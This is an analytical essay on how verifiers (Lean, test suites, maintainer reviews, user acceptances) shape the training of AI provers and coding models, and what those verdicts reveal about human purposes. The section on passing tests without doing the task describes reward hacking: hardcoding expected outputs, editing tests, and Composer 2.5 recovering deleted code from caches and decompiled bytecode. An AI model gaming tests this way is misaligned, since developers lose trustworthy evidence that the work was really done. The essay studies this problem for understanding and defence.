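Suppose one statement says that there are infinitely many primes, and another is a clumsy inequality produced by a translation error. Once AlphaProof can reliably prove the theorem about primes, the theorem's weight falls to 0.001. If AlphaProof proves the inequality on only some attempts, the inequality keeps a weight of 1 and has a thousand times the priority. The rule directs effort to problems at the edge of the network's ability, where it can learn most from training. Because the rule uses only earlier results and fixed numbers, it adds no information about what people find interesting.

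Hubert and colleagues describe understanding "mathematical taste, interestingness or beauty" as an open research question for AI. They raise it when discussing research mathematics, which requires developing new concepts as well as solving existing problems. Lean can check a theorem about a new concept, but it cannot determine whether the concept was worth defining.

### Search, verdict and update

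Once it has a task, AlphaProof searches for a proof step by step. At each state the network suggests six tactics, Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail. If two tactics lead to the same state, the search keeps the one with the lower penalty, which depends on the length of the text and the running time. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and the search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest. It stops at the first complete proof or disproof, or when it reaches its simulation limit. The limit starts at 250, grows by 17% with each recent failure on the same problem, and can reach 16,000.

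Lean then rechecks the whole proof from the beginning, and a separate command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks are reliable only if Lean's kernel has no bugs. Lean's developers published an analysis of one such bug in August 2026, which Xena mentions as a reason some people give for distrusting Lean proofs. A false proof that passed because of a kernel bug would be bad training data, but it would still reveal nothing about anyone's wishes.

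Only successful attempts change the network. Their steps go into a store of 60 million state–tactic pairs, and the network learns to predict which tactic the successful proof used in each state. Failed attempts affect only the matchmaker's later choices. AlphaProof's training is therefore closer to expert iteration than the term "reinforcement learning" suggests.

Mathlib's human proofs supply 10% of every training batch throughout the loop. The main loop ran for a million training steps of 4,096 pairs each, so about 410 million of the pairs it used came from a set of only 300,000. The network therefore trained on each human proof step about 1,400 times on average, about 200 times as often as in the stage devoted to imitation.

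### A cost of one per tactic

Many proofs of the same theorem can pass Lean, and AlphaProof's designers supplied a rule that scores some higher than others. Each tactic subtracts one point, so short proofs score better, but when a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one way of splitting a goal leaves branches of 10 and 2 tactics, and another leaves two branches of 7. The first proof is shorter overall, by 12 tactics to 14, but the second scores higher because its longest branch has 7 tactics rather than 10. Hubert and colleagues chose this version because it encourages splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

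The rule works by steering the search. If T is the estimated number of tactics left on the longest branch, the search gives a move the value

Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

A move is worth 1 if it leaves one tactic to go, 0.91 if it leaves ten and 0.75 if it leaves thirty. The search weighs this value against how strongly the network suggested the move and how often the search has already tried it. Because the search stops at the first success, it never compares two finished proofs. It tends to reach short proofs first, and the network then imitates the proofs the search found.

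This is a tie-break rule based on the designers' judgment that short, balanced proofs are better. They made that judgment once, for every theorem, before training began, so repeated use of the rule reveals nothing more about their preferences, as with a fixed test suite.

A mathematician might not want the resulting proofs. Hubert and colleagues print six of them in a supplement. One, for a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral, includes a separate case for there being no real numbers. Several use "and" as a variable name and put unnecessary brackets around commands. The one-point penalty for each tactic does little to prevent this, since it doesn't depend on how much the tactic contains. Another proof, of an inequality from the 2020 IMO, looks more familiar. It applies the standard inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means and finishes with an automated tactic.

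Six chosen proofs are a small sample, but they suggest that training regularly on Mathlib did not keep AlphaProof's style close to that of Mathlib's authors. The network may well still be able to predict how a person would continue a proof, even though it writes its own differently, because it trained on human proofs throughout.

### Training on variants of one problem

When search alone cannot solve a problem, AlphaProof resumes training on variants of it. Gemini writes variants in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. It works from examples from a curated set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, which illustrate methods that mathematicians use on hard problems. Another program creates more variants by systematically changing the assumptions and goals.

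Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, are then used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for one problem. Each has to be valid Lean, but nobody checks whether it is worth solving. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual loop on the variants and the original together. Older data, drawn from Mathlib and the main model's own samples, rises to 25% of each batch. Once the copy proves the original, work on its variants stops too.

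AlphaProof scored 43.7% on 258 past IMO problems with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. The method raised the score to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of training per problem. On 189 Putnam problems held back from training, the score rose from 39.4% to 56.1%.

Human purpose affects this stage mainly through the choice of the original problem, which somebody wanted solved. The variants stay close to that problem's subject and reflect the 791 examples.

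### From a silver medal to open problems

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out, then tested it on them. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them, each after two or three days of training on variants of the problem. One was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. This was the first time AI had reached medal level.

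Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini, a language model trained on human writing, proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and a proof checker ruled out those that AlphaProof could disprove. This eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

Provers have since improved greatly. On a leaderboard from January 2026, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the lowest-scoring system solved 7 of 672 Putnam problems and the highest-scoring solved 668. By September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported solving all 672. Moalla and colleagues connected a general-purpose model to Lean and solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, as well as eight open research problems. In the same set-up, an inexpensive model matched AlphaProof's earlier score of 50 out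 of 100 on research problems with known solutions, for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Formal proofs have also become very long. Xena describes Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

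Moalla and colleagues' generators are general language models that learned from human writing on a wide range of subjects. Lean checks their proofs, but their mathematical ability comes mostly from training that had little to do with Lean. AlphaProof is therefore the more useful example for anyone who wants a strong prover that has learned little about people, even though cheaper systems now match its results.

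### A ledger of human input

The numbers Hubert and colleagues give let us list what people contributed to AlphaProof and how each contribution reached it.

| Human input | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens | Generator |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | About 300,000 pairs, kept at 10% of each training batch | Generator |
| Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million | Statements |
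| Hand-formalized problems used to train the translator | About 2,500, of which about 50 had explanations | Statements |
| Experts who compared translators | About three people, on 100 problems | Statements |
| Human-formalized starting problems | About 3,500 | Statements |
| Example variants for test-time training | 791 pairs | Statements |
| Extra theorems added to Lean's library | About 100 | Filter, as part of its public rule |
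| Cost per tactic and rule for merging tactics | Two fixed rules | Filter, as tie-break rules |

The rows don't add up to a total because some work appears twice. The 3,500 starting problems include those that the experts had formalized to train the translator. The amounts are also a poor guide to how much each entry reveals about people. Three experts who say which translation they prefer may reveal more about human purposes, answer for answer, than thousands of lines of code.

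No row of the training data contains a person's verdict on one of AlphaProof's proofs. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave its IMO solutions full marks, but only after training had ended, so their verdicts did not affect the system.

Gemini's influence is harder to measure. It wrote nearly all of the statements and many of the variants, and it was trained on human text covering a far wider range of subjects than AlphaProof was. The prover receives only the Lean translations, and a formal statement about integers can carry little else of what Gemini learned. Some patterns could still get through, such as which topics recur and how variables are named.

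Mathlib deserves the closest attention from anyone auditing such a loop, because it influences more than the starting generator. The network may not have absorbed everything in the pairs after going over them seven times, and the main loop presents the same human choices hundreds of times more without passing them through its own filter. An auditor who examined only the newly accepted proofs would miss the tenth of the training data that people wrote and approved.

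### Keeping one correct proof at random

AlphaProof's designers had to decide which correct proofs to favour, which problems to repeat and what to do with failures. Two other provers from 2025 also used Lean as the filter but differed in these choices.

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1.64 million machine-translated statements and 140,000 from an existing collection. In each round the model wrote 16 complete proofs of every statement, and Lean checked them. If several were correct, the team kept one at random. They then trained a new model from the same base on everything collected so far. After eight rounds, the model solved 57.6% of the miniF2F competition problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for the previous best open prover.

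Choosing a proof at random is closest to having no tie-break rule, because on average it preserves the generator's own mix of long and short proofs. But it changes the balance between theorems. A theorem with 12 correct proofs contributes one example, the same as a theorem with only one correct proof, so easy theorems don't dominate the examples.

Lin and colleagues took more care over what the problems meant. They had a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge four times whether each translation kept the original problem's "structure and purpose", and discarded translations with fewer than two favourable judgements. An AI judge with standards learned from human writing therefore selects the statements, although Lean alone still checks the proofs. One likely reason for the extra care is that Goedel-Prover tried only to prove statements. A mistranslation that made a statement false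 would waste all 16 attempts, whereas AlphaProof could learn from disproving it.

The translator's style also affected which theorems yielded training data. Lin and colleagues used two translators. On one problem about an even function, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with the first translator's version and in none with the second's, which introduced a separate definition of "even". On another problem, the second translator's version was easier. Training on both styles worked slightly better than training on either alone.

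From the sixth round the team added Mathlib to the training data. In one comparison, adding it raised the score on university textbook problems from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. They attribute this to subject matter, since Mathlib mostly involves simple manipulation of advanced concepts, while competition problems need long reasoning about elementary ones. So human proofs help with mathematics that resembles them, and a competition prover may lose little without them. The experiment covered a single round of one system, so we can't tell from it what AlphaProof would lose without its 10%.

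Lin and colleagues also tried methods that learn from rejected proofs, and the style of the proofs changed considerably even though no human preference was involved. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred output of a pair more likely than the other. They paired a random correct proof with a random incorrect one for each of 30,000 difficult problems. After training, the model used a tactic called "try" an average of 10.9 times per proof, up from 1.5, and its proofs were about 60% longer. GRPO, which rewarded every correct proof equally, raised the average use of "try" to 5.2.

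The "try" tactic runs another tactic and continues even if that one fails. Adding it to many steps probably makes Lean slightly more likely to accept a proof, and training then reinforces its use. The team relates this to reward hacking, although the accepted proofs are valid. When they made the shortest correct proof the preferred one in each pair, the average fell to 1.1.

### Removing easy problems and learning from errors

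In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice and filtered out statements the model could already prove easily. They began with a list of about 900,000 statements. In each round, they first ran a search that always follows the model's most confident suggestions. If this search proved a statement, they removed the statement from the list and did not train on the proof, even though it was new and correct. They then ran a second search, with some randomness, on the remaining statements and trained on the proofs it found. After ten rounds and a final stage of DPO, the system reached 72.95% on miniF2F, a record at the time.

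In effect, the filter keeps a proof only if Lean accepts it and the model could not easily have proved the theorem. Reinforcement learning tends to make common solutions more common, and the second condition counteracts this by keeping the most predictable proofs out of the data. Xin and colleagues found that their model kept using tactics of many different lengths instead of settling on a few. Like AlphaProof's matchmaker, the rule depends only on how difficult a theorem is for the current model, so even a theorem that every student needs to know drops off the list once it becomes easy.

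The average proof BFS-Prover found grew from 10.2 tactics in an early round to 16.7 in a later one, whereas proofs became shorter in Polu and colleagues' loop. Polu and colleagues used a fixed set of statements and steered the search towards short proofs, while BFS-Prover kept removing easy statements, and those that remained would probably need longer proofs. The opposite trends therefore don't show that one team preferred long proofs and the other short ones, and an auditor can learn little from a change in proof length without knowing how the list of problems changed.

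Xin and colleagues also trained their model on failed tactics from successful searches. At each state along a finished proof, they paired the tactic used in the proof with one that had caused a Lean error. They then used DPO to make the model more likely to choose the tactic that worked and less likely to choose the one that failed. They did this mainly in rounds that produced few new proofs, because it lets the model learn more from each proof. The rejected tactic is a negative example because Lean could not execute it, which anyone with a copy of Lean can confirm.

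Later provers use the error messages themselves. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained models to repair a failed proof after reading Lean's message about it. In one prover's failures on Putnam problems, five kinds of message accounted for more than half of the total, so a repair learned on one theorem often helps with another. A message contains much more information about the mistake than a bare rejection but, like the verdict, adds nothing about what people want.

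The repair examples did bring in something from human writing, through a general language model. For the first round of training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each error and a plan for correcting it, and the prover learned to produce such explanations along with its proofs. Lean checked every corrected proof but could not check the explanations.

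## Running the loop with a test suite

Lean's kernel applies the same rule to every theorem, but a person writes a test suite to check that one program does the specific things they want. Much of what the pass and fail results reveal about that person is accidental, such as the name they gave a function.

### Tasks from old bug fixes

Many public training tasks for coding models come from the history of open-source projects. A user reports a bug in a message called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that fixes the bug and usually adds tests for the fix. Task builders restore the code to its state before the fix, give the model that code and the issue, and hide the new tests. The model writes a patch, a set of edits, which earns a reward of 1 if the new tests pass and the old ones still pass, and 0 otherwise.

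SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks, includes a task if the original fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this check shows only that a model can earn the reward. The tests may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

### Tasks from deleted features

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that as training went on, its model came to solve most of the training problems. It therefore trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way of making these tasks, called feature deletion. An AI agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and deletes code so that the program still works but lacks a particular feature that the tests cover. The model in training then has to restore the feature,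 and the tests determine its reward.

For example, the agent might remove a calendar program's function for finding the next free hour. The tests for that function then fail, and the rest still pass. The model has to write the function again, and nobody has to write a new test.

Tasks made from bug reports can reveal more about people than tasks an agent makes by deleting features. A bug report records something a user wanted, whereas the agent chooses which feature to delete. If the agent makes fifty tasks from one codebase, all fifty use the same test suite, so the extra tasks don't raise the limit on what the verdicts can reveal about the purposes of the programmers who wrote it. Each task in a collection of bug fixes adds new tests, often by a different programmer, which raises that limit.

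According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's reward depended not only on tests but also on whether the code was succinct and followed good engineering practice. The team added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. They watched for new habits during training, such as long trains of thought in code comments, and sometimes added further rewards in response. So even a company that never trains on live user reactions can put a good deal of its own taste into a loop built around tests.

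### What a suite records about its author

One of SWE-Gym's tasks comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue is a request to phase out a certain kind of input, so the code should warn anyone who uses it. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the original programmer's exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined one group of eight attempts, all of which added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different.

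The programmer wanted a warning, and the sentence was just one way to write it. We can separate these in the notation used earlier, where A is the verdict, T the hidden suite and H the human purpose. Because the verdict depends on the purpose only through the suite, what it reveals about the suite splits into two parts:

I(A; T | s, y) = I(A; H | s, y) + I(A; T | H, s, y)

The first term on the right is purpose information. The second covers details of the suite that the author's purposes left open.

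Suppose the programmer would have been happy with any of eight wordings and was equally likely to choose each. An attempt that uses one of them has a one-in-eight chance of passing, so its verdict carries 0.54 bits, all in the second term. The verdict of the hidden test for the median of an even-length list carries one bit, all in the first term, because the programmer cared which convention the function used.

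Accidental details still matter to someone who wants a model that knows little about people. To guess a function name or warning that the task doesn't state, a model has to predict what a developer would write, and training on thousands of such tasks probably makes it better at that. It would learn a limited amount about people this way, more about programmers' habits than their wishes.

The model may also have memorized the answer. According to Cursor's report on Composer 2, OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the original fixes from memory. In a training loop, an over-specific test would reward that kind of recall and strengthen what the generator had absorbed from human text.

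### Tests that are too strict or too loose

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examines SWE-Bench Pro, whose builders took its tasks from project histories in the same way. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while panels of five software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

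Most of the faults were of four kinds. Some tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. Other descriptions suggested the wrong behaviour, and some tests covered so little that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers identified thin coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%, so tests that accept incomplete fixes may be easier to miss.

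OpenAI attributes these faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into the code). The programmers have no reason to make those tests fair to an outsider who solves the problem differently.

Zhang and colleagues found the same faults in training data when they audited SWE-Gym. Two families of AI models checked each requirement in the new tests against the issue. A suspected fault counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had such a fault. About half of these involved behaviour that the issue had not asked for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

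Some tasks could be saved by adding the missing requirement to the task statement. On these tasks, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, and for one task a single added sentence raised successes from zero to seven. The tests stayed the same in nearly every case, so the added text told the model about a requirement the tests already checked.

Faults do the most damage to training when they are in tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Under GRPO, a task affects training only when attempts at it receive different rewards. In one training set, faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups of attempts but only 0.9% of the groups with differing rewards. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards. In these tasks, training can favour attempts that match an unstated detail over equally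 good ones that do not.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such gain. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing misleading rewards and how much came from replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones.

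Loose tests were also common. At least 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and the audit could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. The team added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but a model trained on them hardly adapted. In two runs, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model that had never trained on them.

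AI models can't yet be relied on to write better test suites. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on patches already known to be right or wrong. The best system's tests caught the original bug and passed the reference fix on 59.29% of tasks. They also met the requirements for accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones on only 9.21% of all tasks.

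### Passing the tests without doing the task

A wrong patch that passes the tests may be an honest mistake, but a model can also learn reward hacking, which here means passing the tests in ways that defeat the aim of the task. For example, it can write a program that returns the expected answers for the test inputs and nonsense for everything else. It may also change the test files if it has access to them, or find the answer in its working environment. The general problem is older than language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that earlier automatic repair programs also produced patches that did little more than fit the tests.

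Cursor used AI agents to monitor the training of Composer 2.5 and found two elaborate cases this way. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name, inputs and outputs). In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

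This behavior can spread without anyone intending it. Suppose a model tries to rebuild a feature honestly in 95% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. In the other 5%, it searches for traces of the deleted code, which works 90% of the time. Hacks then make up 19% of the passing attempts. If the model trains on the passing attempts and the success rates stay the same, that share rises to 52% in the next round and 83% in the one after.

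In practice, the honest success rate would rise with training, which would slow the process. But moving to harder tasks lowers that rate again, and the shortcut may work just as well on a hard feature as on an easy one. Strict tests probably favor the shortcut even more. If the tests call a function by a name that the task statement doesn't give, recovering the old signature may be the only dependable way to pass.

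A hack that passes gives information about the tests. Suppose a model writes a median function that returns 2 for every list, and the suite accepts it. This shows that every test in the suite expects 2, but not whether the author wanted the average of the two middle values or the lower one, because the function would have passed the same suite either way. In the equation above, this information belongs to the second term. If the model trains on enough of these outputs, it becomes good at predicting what suites fail to check, and possibly at gaming other kinds of oversight.

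### The same patches before tests and maintainers

A test suite can be accurate and complete and still miss things that maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project, where the task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. The maintainers wanted the whole message of a multi-line warning to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and printed the others directly. Both versions print the same text, so no test of the output can distinguish them. The maintainers reject the model's version because it would break if somebody later changed where warnings go.

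METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often the two filters disagree. It used patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. Four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of the patches, covering 95 issues.

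METR tried to make the reviews realistic. It put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and asked the maintainers to accept it or request changes as they normally would. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the patch. Hiding this matters because maintainers can react to who wrote a patch as well as to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting low-quality AI contributions ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me".

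The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers accept its patches on 25%, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives 37%, so the adjusted gap is 23 points.

Across the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). Even allowing for noise in the reviews, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

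For most rejections, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons. The first two were that the patch did not solve the problem, or that it solved the problem but broke something else. A fuller test suite could in principle catch both, so these rejections mostly caught errors that the tests had missed. The third was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions, and that judgment depends on what maintainers want. The mix of reasons varied between models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

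A patch can also pass its tests with harmless but unneeded edits in it, much as Lean accepts proofs with useless steps. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed their tests.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend went the other way.

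The size of the gap is more reliable, although it also varies, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found valid patches among the failures for only one of 27 issues. But Zhang and colleagues cite a later OpenAI audit, which found that tests rejected correct fixes in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail. If such tests were common in METR's sample, the true gap is smaller.

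Other limits concern the setting. The issues were old, the project's usual automatic checks were unavailable, and a maintainer may have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

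### How much one maintainer's verdict can carry

The 68% figure allows a rough estimate of the information in a single review. Suppose every maintainer has a settled judgement of each patch, and that the verdict they give is the opposite of it 32% of the time, whichever way the judgement goes. Information theory calls this a binary symmetric channel. The most that one verdict can then reveal about the settled judgement is

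1 − h(0.32) = 1 − 0.904 ≈ 0.1 bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a coin that comes up heads with probability p. At that rate a developer would need at least ten verdicts to learn what one noiseless answer could convey. Part of even that tenth of a bit would concern correctness.

This is only an illustration, and it rests on a rough assumption. METR measured how often maintainers reject patches that a project once accepted, but not how often they accept patches they would normally refuse. If they never accept such patches, noise affects only good patches, so dividing by 0.68 gives exactly the right correction and the cap rises to about 0.48 bits.

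The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. On average, maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were close calls. If, at the extreme, 64% of verdicts were coin tosses and the rest were always right, the overall error rate would still be 32%, but someone who could tell the clear cases from the close ones would get an average of 0.36 bits per verdict.

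The sample is also small, at 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the cap in the symmetric case anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.3 bits. Some of the apparent noise may be real information about people. A maintainer who rejects a patch that a colleague merged years ago may want something different than the colleague did, or the project's standards may have changed.

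Merges in everyday work are probably harder to interpret than METR's reviews. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests from AI agents by hand and found that the outcomes reflected both the quality of the agents' work and how each project was run, and that some rejections had no recorded reason. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes for slow code and found that 18 delivered the improvement and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for merged human pull requests in the same projects.

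A noisy verdict on a patch might reveal only 0.1 bits, but a thousand independent verdicts could reveal up to about 100 bits if each concerned something the others left open. A maintainer's written comments can reveal far more, but a loop that trains only on whether patches were accepted discards them.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The closest later evidence is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether a patch is correct, stays within its task, and follows the project's conventions. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero.

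In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. So even strong recent models often fall short of what maintainers would want. But we can't tell from these scores whether the gap that METR found has narrowed, because FrontierCode has harder tasks, reports no separate score for tests alone, and doesn't include a second review of patches that people had already merged.

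FrontierCode also filters patches differently from METR's study, in which a maintainer looked at each one. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, and programs and an AI judge apply them. If a developer used such criteria to train a model, the criteria would act much like a large hidden test suite. They would contain more information about human purposes than ordinary tests do, because they record what maintainers think about design and style.

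## Running the loop with people's acceptances

Cursor trains one of its models, Tab, on its customers' live reactions instead of criteria written in advance. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit in the company's code editor and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that Cursor sends new versions of the model to users throughout the day and trains on their reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most other companies train on fixed data sets or paid raters' labels and release a new model every few months.

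The hurry has a mathematical reason. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward J. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward, that direction is

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The average E has to be taken over actions that the current model chose. After an update, the reactions already collected are to the previous version's actions, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect reactions to it before it can update the model again.

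### A reward for showing or staying silent

Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer is reasonably likely to accept it. To set the threshold at 25%, Jackson and colleagues give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive exactly when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. To set any other threshold c, the reward is 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. The reward Cursor uses in practice is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code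 and suggest more there.

The choice of threshold is a judgement about programmers' time. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) derived the best threshold for saving time. Ignoring the delay in generating a suggestion, it is the time needed to check the suggestion divided by the time saved by editing an accepted suggestion instead of writing the code by hand. If checking takes 3 seconds, editing 4 and writing 16, the threshold is 3/(16 − 4), or 25%. In practice these times are hard to estimate. Their best predictor of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so a company will probably use one threshold for everybody.

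The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Most of the measured gain thus comes from Tab showing fewer suggestions. Programmers get fewer interruptions, but these figures don't establish that Tab writes more code that they want.

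### The small human model inside Tab

Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab learns an internal representation of the probability that a person will accept a suggestion, or at least of whether that probability exceeds 25%. This would be a small human model, because it predicts what a person will do. They did not look for it inside the network, but the inference is reasonable. The best choice between showing and hiding a suggestion depends on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so a model that usually chooses well must be computing something equivalent.

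How much the model has to learn about people depends on what determines whether they accept its output. Mozannar and colleagues trained a predictor on the reactions of 535 Microsoft programmers to about 169,000 suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a similar tool. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, it rated the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Including the programmer's identity improved its predictions slightly. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. With those labels, a predictor's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.6%. So acceptance depends a good deal on the programmer's state of mind, not just on the code, and training for acceptance rewards a model for inferring that state from whatever clues it has.

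A developer can keep the prediction of whether a user will accept a suggestion outside the generator. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a separate formula with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the formula predicted acceptance. They chose policy gradients instead so that they could reuse what their Tab model had already learned about code. A separate formula is better for someone who wants a generator that contains little information about people, because a developer can delete the formula without changing the generator. Tab uses the same parameters to predict acceptance and to write code.

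Tab also learns from rejections. Lean's rejections concern only the proof, but a programmer may reject good code because it came at the wrong time, and the −0.25 reward then teaches the model about timing. Near the threshold for showing a suggestion, one verdict carries at most 0.81 bits. If Tab hides a suggestion that the programmer would have welcomed, nobody reacts and the model learns nothing. Policy gradient methods depend on some randomness in the model's choices, so Tab occasionally shows such a suggestion.

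### Reactions to whole edits

Tab's users judge a few lines at a time. Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent, whose users judge larger pieces of work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues justify this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) on the grounds that people are hard to simulate. A company can closely replicate the computer a coding agent runs on, but a simulated user introduces errors that training on real users avoids.

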